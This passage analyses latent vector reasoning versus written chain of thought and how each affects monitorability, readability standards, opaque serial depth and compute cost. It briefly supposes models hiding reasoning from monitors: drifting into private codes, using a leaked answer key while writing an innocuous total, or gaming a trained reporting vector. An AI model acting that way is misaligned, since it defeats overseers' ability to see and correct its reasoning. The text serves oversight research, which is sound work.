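A model's calculated depth depends heavily on which points in its computation count as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate that DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times as deep as the matching ordinary Gemma model if the state it passes between steps is unreadable, and 1.1 times as deep if that state is readable.

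Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether people can understand the information at a given point in a model's computation. One is to test whether a monitor can use that information to answer questions about the model's behaviour. The other is to look at what training rewarded. People can probably understand the information if training mainly rewarded imitating human text, but probably can't if it rewarded only usefulness to the model's later steps. The researchers leave open whether continuous thoughts are understandable, and assume for their calculations that they aren't.

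Sheffield and colleagues, mostly at Redwood, use a stricter rule based on how developers build and train the model. A step is readable only if it consists of tokens whose meanings come from pretraining on human-understandable material, and the model must still treat them as that kind of material. Coconut's thoughts fail this test, as do Soft Thinking's blends of token embeddings, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept. Most blends in QwQ-32B were close to a single token, which supports Brown-Cohen and colleagues' more lenient view for that model, but further training could change this.

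Sentence-space models also fare differently under the two standards. An LCM is trained to produce vectors close to the embeddings of human sentences, so its vectors could well count as readable under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' second test. However well they decode, they fail Sheffield and colleagues' rule because they are continuous.

How useful a decoded sentence is to an overseer depends largely on whether the model uses it as input to the next step. In Hwang and colleagues' Discretized mode it does, so the reasoning has to pass through the text. In Continuous mode the next step uses the embedding instead, so even a good translation doesn't shorten the chain of hidden calculation.

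Passing every step of a model's reasoning through text may not make it readable. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a model that uses a natural language autoencoder to turn each final state into a long passage of text and then back into a vector. If the text is detailed enough to rebuild the vector almost perfectly, passing the text is little different from passing the vector itself. They don't count such text as readable, because training has optimized it to store the vector's contents, whatever the words appear to mean. Hwang and colleagues' decoder is a better starting point because it learned to write human-readable reasoning steps.

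The stricter rule also has a large gap. It counts a chain of thought as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, because it is based on the model's design and not the resulting text. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that evaluators can apply the rule before training. A developer could therefore report a low depth for a model that nobody can monitor, so Redwood also asks for monitorability tests.

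### Could latent reasoning make oversight easier?

Some also argue, tentatively, for latent reasoning on safety grounds. They expect written reasoning to stop being informative anyway. Training pushes models towards whatever works, so a larger model's chain of thought may drift into a private code or leave out what matters. Developers would then have given up the efficiency of vectors to keep written reasoning that no longer helps them oversee the model.

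OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some architectural changes help models reason without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent, although it calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies.

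Developers may be able to slow the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output. It needs no labelled misbehaviour and doesn't train the model against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three kinds of model whose chains earlier training had made less informative. But a chain can predict an answer without showing where it came from, as when a model copies from an answer key and writes out a flawless derivation.

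The next claim is that reasoning in vectors would avoid some of the pressure that distorts written reasoning. A model uses largely the same weights to write its reasoning and its answers, so training it to give polite, harmless-looking answers may teach it to write polite, harmless-looking reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also take this risk seriously. Continuous thoughts look nothing like answers, so they might be less affected.

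That is plausible but untested, and training affects vectors differently from written tokens. Sheffield and colleagues point out that training can adjust a continuous state directly, in small steps, to make it more useful to later layers. Nothing in that process keeps the state's meaning understandable to people. With written tokens, training mostly searches among texts that the model might already produce. Some proponents suggest using separate weights for reasoning and answers, but a developer could also do that with written reasoning.

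A single vector that holds a whole thought might be easier to interpret than a thought spread over many tokens that influence one another. An overseer would have fewer vectors to examine, and a language model trained to describe activations could translate each vector into text, perhaps including details that a written chain of thought would omit.

A compact thought may still mix several ideas, though. In Coconut, much of the influence passes directly from early thoughts to the last one, bypassing those in between, so reading each vector separately can miss how they fit together. Most of the computation also happens between layers, as it does in a model that reasons in words. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for reading activations can fully replace written reasoning, and expect them to work less well on larger models. Proponents can fairly answer that overseers will need such tools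 anyway if written reasoning declines.

But that argument supports developing the tools now, on models that also write out their reasoning, and doesn't justify giving up written reasoning. Both sides agree that latent reasoning would be acceptable if an overseer could learn as much from the vectors as from the text. Until tools meet that standard, a developer that switches to vectors gives up a working monitor for one that may be developed later.

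### What readable steps cost

Developers will also care how much computation each approach requires. Hwang and colleagues measured this for their GPT-2 models on Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks. Written reasoning took 58.69 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) per problem. Continuous mode, which reasons in vectors, took 28.57. Discretized mode, which also decodes every step and encodes it again, took 52.26, or 83% more than Continuous mode.

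Discretized mode still used 11% less compute than written reasoning. Its decoder generates just as many words, but attends only to the current sentence instead of the whole solution. Blocksworld solutions averaged about nine steps, and on shorter problems the repeated decoding and encoding can cancel out the saving. Discretized mode was also 8 points less accurate than written reasoning on Blocksworld, so a developer who wants readable steps has little reason to choose it for this task. There is more reason to choose continuous mode, which used about half as much compute as written reasoning and came within 4 points of its accuracy.

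As a compromise, the reasoning could pass through text only at certain points. Korbak and colleagues list such hybrids as a subject for research. In a nine-step solution, a developer might decode and re-encode the third and sixth steps. If the extra computation is proportional to the number of such steps, the total would be about 34.5 GFLOPs.

The table compares these options. The third column gives the number of passes through a GPT-2-sized network between one piece of text and the next, as a rough proxy for opaque serial depth. In Discretized mode, for example, the information goes through the encoder, the latent model and the decoder. The hybrid's figures and all the pass counts are estimates from the design, not measurements.

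| Design | GFLOPs per problem | Passes between texts | What the overseer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 58.69 | 1 | Every word of the working |
| Discretized, every step | 52.26 | 3 | Every sentence that the next step reads |
| Text after every third step | about 34.5 | 5 | Two intermediate sentences that the model reads back |
| Continuous | 28.57 | 10 | Translations that the model itself doesn't read |

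The hybrid's figure of five passes holds only if, after the third step, the model loses access to the vectors from the first three steps and keeps only the text. If it can still access them, information can bypass the text, and the hidden chain is as long as in Continuous mode. Removing the vectors might lower accuracy, because the text then has to carry everything the model needs from the earlier steps.

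Requiring text at fixed intervals also leaves gaps. A model could decide to use a leaked answer key in the fourth step and write only an innocuous total after the sixth. A developer might instead require text before consequential actions, such as sending a payment, but the model may already have made its decision by then. The overseer would learn what the model was about to do, and perhaps a reason for it, but not the reasoning that led to the decision.

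Developers could also leave the reasoning in vectors and train some of them to be readable. SIM-CoT does something like this with its auxiliary decoder. The decoder adds computation during training, but none in use unless an overseer runs it, which could be done later on a sample of suspicious cases. A developer could also train one vector to indicate something specific, such as whether the model relied on a hint.

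This takes little extra work because it leaves the model's way of reasoning unchanged, but that is also its weakness. SIM-CoT's decoder barely helped a monitor detect hint use, and a vector trained to report on hints would need labelled examples like those in that experiment. Rewarding the report could also teach the model to produce a reassuring report while doing its actual reasoning in other vectors. The Frontier Model Forum advises against training chains of thought to "look nice" for much the same reason. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping some tests out of training and checking whether changing the reporting vector changes the answer.
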